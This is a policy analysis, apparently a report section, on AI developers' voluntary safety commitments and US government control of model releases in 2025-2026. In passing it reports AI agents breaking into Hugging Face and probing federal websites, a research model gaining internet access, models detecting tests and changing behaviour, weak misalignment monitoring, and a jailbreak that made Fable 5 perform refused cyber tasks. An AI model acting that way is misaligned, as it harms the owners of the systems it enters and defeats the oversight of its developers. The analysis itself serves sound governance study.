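Insurance might supply the missing penalty. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants a law that requires developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. The policies on sale in 2025 covered only small and medium accidents. Thomas is more doubtful, because nuclear operators were already insured at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and private insurers still offer them only $500 million of cover. Trout accepts that the earlier insurance didn't prevent the accident, but the utilities didn't own that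 insurer, and he thinks companies watch one another more closely when they share the losses.

The AI industry also only partly meets the condition of having a regulator in reserve. The federal government can use export controls, as it did in June, and can test the models that developers agree to show it. But it has no AI equivalent of the NRC, which permanently stations inspectors at nuclear plants. If an industry body for AI found problems as serious as those at Peach Bottom, it could take its evidence to the federal government, but no federal agency has a general power to shut the developer down.

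## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

The largest AI developers have done much of what they promised, at least formally. But Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before it had to be met, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have kept many of their other promises.

Some of these promises are in a developer's own safety framework, and others are in pacts between a group of companies and a government. The frameworks matter more from day to day because they set out when a company may train or release a particular model.

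### From threshold to release

A safety framework consists mostly of promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will put certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar documents by March 2026.

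Under Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons, for example, a model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. It then needs a stricter set of protections, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level), instead of the standard set, ASL-2, required for models below the threshold.

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic tested a new model, Claude Opus 4, against this threshold. The tests ranged from quick written questions about laboratory work to longer trials. In one trial, people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

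Anthropic therefore added the ASL-3 safeguards. Separate AI programs called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers and block material about these weapons. The company also made the model's weights harder to steal. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and Anthropic released the model in May 2025.

This is a good result for self-governance. No law required the safeguards, and Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to build better classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first one, and some companies later added their own classifiers against biological weapons.

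But Anthropic made every judgement in this process itself, including what the test results meant. Given the same ambiguous results, a less careful company could have released the model without extra protection. It would have had a reason to, since admitting that a model has crossed a threshold triggers expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic pointed to this incentive as a problem when it later rewrote the policy.

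The tests have also become less informative. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can't use them to argue that the risk is low. But a pass doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in real laboratories, but its results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they finish. Rost also points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour.

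### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and reward people who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

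The July text applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. A company could therefore sign and have few obligations until it built a model that surpassed them. In September the White House changed the wording for new signatories to cover models more powerful than their own best model.

Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no items. For example, the commitment on protecting weights became three items: cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting which employees have access. A company got a point for an item if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

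The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. This may be because members take safety more seriously, but they are also among the largest developers and have more staff to write reports.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50 percent. Weak protection matters because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

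These scores may understate or overstate actual compliance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence, and that it may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some signatories also barely develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. But the study left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so a company that wrote confidently about a weak programme could still earn the point.

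The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies might have done most of this anyway, since they had commercial reasons to test their products and prevent theft. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of the uncertainty. The White House created no way to monitor them, and it asked companies to report publicly on their models but not on how they were meeting the other commitments. They recommend that future commitments use precise wording, fit the kind of company making them, and let the public verify compliance.

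In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a stronger promise to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level, which is the closest any pact has come to an industry-wide promise to stop.

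Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, so at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories still had none a year after the deadline. Most of the leading American developers had published a framework, though Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it that August.

Companies and their critics have also disagreed about what the commitments require once a company has a framework. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish details of the safety tests until weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul commitments include openness but no deadline for publishing test results, so neither side could prove its case.

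### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original framework contained the best-known promise by a single company to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the wording: the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models get ahead of its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, the company published version 3.0 of the framework without that promise.

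The promise had always been weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this exception to cases where a competitor without equivalent safeguards had passed a dangerous threshold or soon would. In a close race, that could happen at any time. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic did not correct people who believed the promise was binding.

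Anthropic said in explaining the change that it had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company also doubted that it could meet its own higher standards alone. The research organisation RAND had said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

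Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply with them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept all its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, but protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation. Anthropic previously started from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did less, but it now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The terms on competitors, previously in a footnote, now have their own appendix.

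Anthropic also raised the threshold for models that can do AI research. The next threshold had been a model that could fully replace a junior researcher at the company. If a model reached that level, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, the threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer promises to make the case by itself.

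Anthropic promised more openness in place of the pause. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report in which it estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why it decided to go ahead. The reports also cover models that only its own staff use, if those add significant risk. A separate roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

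Reactions were divided. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think an honest retreat is better because Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway, and if it had left the promise in place and then used the exception, it would have been tempted to play down how much danger its model added.

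Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but Anthropic still gave up a public promise. As they also point out, releasing a dangerous model in breach of that promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A long report that admits to high risk will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will drop their own promises without publishing similar reports. If competition makes such promises impossible to keep, they say, Anthropic should push harder for legislation, which Amodei has since done.

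Anthropic didn't technically break its promise, because it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels at which it might have had to pause. But the result is much the same for anyone relying on the promise. The company could withdraw it with a blog post, and did so just as it was about to become hard to keep. Anthropic then issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of the policy by the end of May. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to its policy.

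### OpenAI's pauses

The clearest examples of restraint in 2026 came from OpenAI. Its framework includes a threshold called Critical, at which the company must have safeguards in place during a model's development, not only at its release. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: an upcoming model, Astra, might meet this threshold for cyberattacks, and the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

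Accounts differ on how much training OpenAI paused in August. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, while ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) that only some training was affected. Axios described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

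In September OpenAI went further and announced a halt to training its latest models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the company's second pause in three months.

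OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October and gives a different trigger, a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. If the start date is right, the public heard about the pause about five days after it began. Before resuming, the company changed its procedures so that frontier training runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

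OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

These decisions count in favour of self-governance. Idle computing power is expensive, rivals kept working, and no law obliged OpenAI to stop. In August, OpenAI also did roughly what its framework required for a model that might be at the Critical level.

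On the other hand, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had got out of control. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored security concerns staff raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. Both pauses were short, and OpenAI alone decided what they covered and when they ended. They also came while politicians, journalists and lawyers were paying attention, so it is hard to know how much the company would have done without that pressure.

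The conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that a company's written promises are a poor guide to when it will pause or delay its work. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it still delayed a stage of training in the autumn. OpenAI paused in September after an accident, and the pause seems to have had little to do with any threshold in its framework.

### What an outside reviewer found

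Anthropic's Risk Reports are the main replacement for its promise to pause, so it matters whether they are reliable. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that it covers three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

On 20 October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its review of the part on misalignment. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that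 the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but someone who read only the published report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, the case for their safety gets weaker with each new model, and the company will have to show that its safeguards work. METR's review implies that Anthropic couldn't show this in October.

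Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting the criticism. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. The February policy requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has cut a great deal from the public report. Anthropic said at the time that none of its current models required one. Unlike INPO, though, METR has no regulator to back it up and can only publish its opinion.

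### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a White House lunch with technology executives, President Trump published a pact called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #83* that it is also titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

Trump signed it himself. The other signers were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

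The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as Roll Call quotes it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of protection:

1. Each company sets up "robust internal controls" to track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
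2. People inside the company monitor the models and have enough authority to do it properly.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the reports from inside and outside.

The accord carries no penalties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Trump also compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Earlier the same day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development.

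The signatories left room for legislation, agreeing in the text that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested that Congress could find out which self-imposed rules the companies could work within, then perhaps turn them into some kind of certification. But House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had been at the lunch, did not commit to legislating. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills in Congress that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, and all three bills go far beyond the accord.

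Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for in some form, or had promised to. Its most useful additions are the outside auditor and the board committee, since the 2023 commitments included no way to check whether anyone kept them.

The accord's design is still weak by the standards that Wang and colleagues proposed. "Robust" could mean almost anything. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as companies whose main business is frontier models. Each company's auditors send their reports to its own board, which can keep them private.

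The accord also contains no promise to slow down or withhold a model. This avoids the antitrust problem of companies agreeing to limit output, but leaves the most difficult subject unaddressed. Amodei, who had called for a slowdown that month, said after the meeting that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

### Deadlines from the Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took charge of the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is one of its vice chairs. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI.

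The task force has taken a firmer tone than the accord. The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) quotes the task force's leaders warning companies that reporting problems late or correcting them inadequately "will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks and other incidents. But according to the White House, the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

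The task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting in early December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines from the White House's statement. The table matches them to the four parts of the accord.

| Promise in the accord | Deadline | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Each company writes its own standards |
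| Internal monitoring | A team by 31 December 2026 | The team works for the company |
| External audit | An auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | A first meeting by 31 January 2027 | Companies only "aim" to hold it |

The dates make the accord easier to check. By the new year anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, whereas in October nobody could have said whether its controls were robust. But companies can meet every deadline without making a model any safer. The auditor is also due a month before the standards it will presumably audit against, so its early work may largely be helping to set them. It is also unclear who is qualified to do such an audit.

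The answers to the three questions have hardly changed. Each company writes its own rules. Its staff, an auditor it chooses, and a committee of its board check compliance. Under the accord, only the company can stop a release.

Trump has defended leaving the checking to the companies, telling reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for somebody from outside to get into. But the accord gives this difficult job to an outside auditor, and METR's work for Anthropic shows that outsiders with enough access can find real weaknesses.

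### Is a pact with a president still self-governance?

A commitment signed by the president is still voluntary in the usual sense of the word, because his signature doesn't create a legal duty. The 2023 commitments are a useful precedent. They outlasted the Biden administration, and Trump's government never cancelled them, but no official was responsible for monitoring them.

The September accord differs because the government stayed involved. Federal officials now meet with the companies, publish deadlines for them and are building a system for reporting incidents. The companies agreed to those deadlines voluntarily, but they were dealing with intelligence and defence officials whose goodwill they need. A chief executive might reasonably feel some pressure to comply with a request from Clayton.

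This kind of pressure could make the companies keep their promises without any law, but it depends on what the administration wants at the time, and the administration also wants other things from them. At the September meeting Trump praised their investment and defended their data centres, which many communities oppose. The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. This doesn't show that money shaped the accord, but it gives outsiders a reason to want a checker that neither side chooses, especially since a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

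The accord might also become more formal. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If membership were compulsory and a federal agency oversaw it, the organisation would resemble FINRA, and the companies would have moved from self-regulation to co-regulation. Without those features, it would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years.

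For now, the task force can't fine a company that misses the 31 December deadline, because the accord doesn't give it that power. Officials who wanted to punish the company would have to use powers meant for other purposes, such as export controls or government contracting.

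## How has national security changed who decides on releases?

By the time six companies signed the September accord, the Trump administration had used export controls and government contracting against one of them, Anthropic. It had also persuaded OpenAI to hold back its strongest model for two weeks. The administration did this without any new law from Congress, relying on older statutes, requests that a company would find hard to refuse, and testing rules it has kept secret.

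### A quarrel over military use

In the contracting dispute, which came first, Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Published accounts put the designation in February or March. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, as AP (2026) reported, and Anthropic sued.

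OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon made similar agreements with seven AI companies, but not with Anthropic (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Anthropic's limits may have changed which companies supply the military but not what the military does.

The lawsuit was still under way in late July, so no court had made a final ruling on whether the Pentagon could treat an American company this way. In practice, the ban was far from complete. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that agencies could still use Anthropic's models during the court fight. It also reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department,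 which had labelled Anthropic a risk as a supplier.

### Alarm over Mythos

Officials became much more interested in model releases in April, when Anthropic told them what Mythos could do. David Sacks, the president's adviser, complained on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought Amodei had frightened people but conceded there was "some truth to it".

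Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to companies and organisations that it selected, through an initiative called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Government agencies wanted to join. By the end of the month, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) discusses, the government was opposing Anthropic's plan to add more companies, saying there was too little computing power to serve them. Anthropic replied that it had enough computing power and called its talks with the government collaborative. If the report was right, officials were trying to influence who could use a private company's model before the president had signed anything on the subject.

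In early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting every new model. Some officials wanted a weaker version that would let the government see new models first but not block them (both options are described in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Trump signed something close to the weaker version.

### Executive Order 14409

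Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its title is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and its third section sets up a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well an AI model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
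4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its first trusted partners. News reports often describe them as coming before public release, which may be weeks later. Officials can examine the model, but the order has no step in which they pass or fail it and no provision for what happens if they dislike what they find.

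The process is voluntary. The order expressly rules out reading this section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no right to sue the government under it, so a participating company couldn't use it to hold officials to the 30-day limit in court.

A model counts as a covered frontier model only if it is skilled at cyberattacks. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might also decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

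### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Ten days after the voluntary process began, the government intervened much more forcefully. Anthropic had just released two models, Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version for everybody. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees.

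Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans therefore lost access to Fable 5 too, although the letter restricted only foreigners.

A report by researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, seems to have prompted the directive. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases by frontier developers.

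Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but people with less at stake agreed, including more than 100 cybersecurity leaders in an open letter. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those of other public models. Their opinion is fairly strong evidence that the Amazon finding alone didn't justify the shutdown, though officials may have known something else. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", which suggests that the company's attitude mattered as well as the model.

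The government reversed its order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain named organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after it had gone offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, according to a DW report on a letter seen by Reuters. The agreement therefore extended beyond the two existing models that the order had covered. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions.

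### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 Sol when, on 24 June, Sam Altman told employees that the government wanted a small group of partners to have the model first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this period. The request came from talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. That is right for a launch, though the reported objection to wider access for Mythos was similar.

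OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave the model to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had found that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. OpenAI had planned a general launch, so the government's request held back a model that the company's own rules would have let it release. The company called the limited release a short-term step and said it did not want government control over early access to become the norm.

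Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and the model became generally available the next day. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had waited briefly for officials before selling its main product, though no statute required it to.

On 17 July CNBC reported that officials were now choosing who got early access to the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, under a programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the companies had previously made these choices themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was voluntary and denied that it provided "approvals for AI releases".

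The two accounts may be compatible. Choosing the customers for a preview is formally different from approving a release, but the difference is slight for the company, since a preview without approved customers has no users. Altman had also told his staff in June that officials were "approving" access, so at least one company involved understood the arrangement as approval.

### Testing rules that few people have seen

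On 4 August the White House showed its framework, the rules for the voluntary process, to selected companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. It decided not to publish the framework. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

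Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings and spoke to Axios. According to *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, if they are "state-of-the-art" and carry national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, the developer limits its own employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

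Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, since a model's abilities can change late in development. But by then the company has already spent the money to train the model and is eager to sell it, and its staff may have been using it for months.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This gap is strange in a security policy because nobody can recall published weights, so a review before publication would be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. One plausible explanation is that the administration has promised to support open American models as an alternative to Chinese ones.

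By 10 September, CBS News had reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but still hadn't released it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote that it was an open question whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch.

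### What the law lets officials demand

The administration has used several kinds of power, and they differ a good deal in what they can compel.

| Power | Use in 2026 | What it can compel | What it can't clearly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June | A licence before foreigners get controlled technology, even inside the United States | Stop sales to Americans, or cover remote use of a model |
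| Procurement | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Terms for the government's own use, or exclusion from its contracts | Stop sales to private customers |
| Defense Production Act | No announced use on a model release | Priority for defence orders, and information about an industry | Forbid a release |
| Executive Order 14409 | The testing framework | Work by federal agencies | Make a company take part |

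Export control was the only one of these that took a product off the market, and its legal basis is doubtful. The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that a particular export needs a licence. It has done so fairly often for computer chips going to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

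The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) examined the letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*. Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The firm thought the public evidence partly supported the worry about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to demand a licence for every foreign person in every country.

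The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software over the internet was not an export. When a customer in London types a question into Fable 5, they receive an answer, but the model stays on Anthropic's computers. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

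Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended within weeks, which may have left the court little to decide. Challengers are also at a disadvantage because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company mostly has to show that officials went beyond the statute or the Constitution, so an unreasonable decision may survive if it was within their power.

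Procurement is legally safer for the government, which can choose its suppliers within limits. It has less effect on releases because the largest developers earn most of their money from other customers. But a supply-chain designation can hurt a company more than a lost contract if defence contractors stop using its products in their own work.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct scarce supplies and make companies fill defence orders before others. It also lets officials demand information, and President Biden relied on it for a 2023 order that made developers report on their most powerful models. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office. A president could perhaps use the act to obtain a model for the military or to learn about one in training, but it would be an awkward basis for keeping a model from the public, because it exists mainly to get things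 produced.

No federal statute clearly allows an official to stop a company from offering a new model to Americans. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from existing law or a new act of Congress. Several bills would provide that authority. Until one passes, the administration's influence over companies comes mostly from what they think it might do next.

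### Is this licensing?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thinks the voluntary process was a licensing system from the start. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had called the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion, but the White House rejects that description.

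Licensing is de facto when a company needs official consent to release a product even though no statute requires a licence. The term would fit AI only if developers sought consent before releasing a model, officials sometimes refused, and a company that released its model anyway expected to be punished.

There is good evidence that companies seek the government's consent, or something close to it, before releasing models. OpenAI waited for approval in July. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government one of its cybersecurity models before release, and Anthropic has promised to cooperate on future models.

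There is less evidence that officials have blocked releases. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He also said that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, which he compared to a secret regulatory regime. He didn't name the models or his sources. If he is right, officials have for months been deciding whether models can be released, which is the central job of a licensing agency.

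It is less clear that developers are punished for disobeying officials. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for nineteen days, but there is no public sign that officials had told it not to launch, and it had spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with the US government before the launch. The broader lesson for other companies was that a developer on bad terms with the administration could lose its best product over a weekend. No public case yet shows a developer releasing a model after officials asked it to wait, which would be the best test of whether complying with such requests is really voluntary.

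The phrase seems accurate for closed models with strong hacking abilities from the few leading American companies. It is wrong for open models, and probably for less advanced ones, since many of the companies that make them appear to fall outside the framework.

The phrase may also make the system sound better for developers than it is, because they now carry much of the burden of a licence without the security that normally comes with one. A drug maker with FDA approval knows what it proved, can sell the drug until the agency formally withdraws permission, and can contest the withdrawal. Anthropic, by contrast, had cooperated with government testers and still lost its product about three days after launch.

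### What companies and the public lose

With a published standard, a company knows what it has to fix. But the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to work out the problem from conversations. Lutnick lifted the controls on terms he and Anthropic had negotiated privately, so OpenAI and Google couldn't learn from them what the government would accept next time.

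The NSA's director helps write the classified tests and also decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, some of which already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. It also calls for public criteria for trusted partners, because a hospital or bank that is refused early access currently can't find out why.

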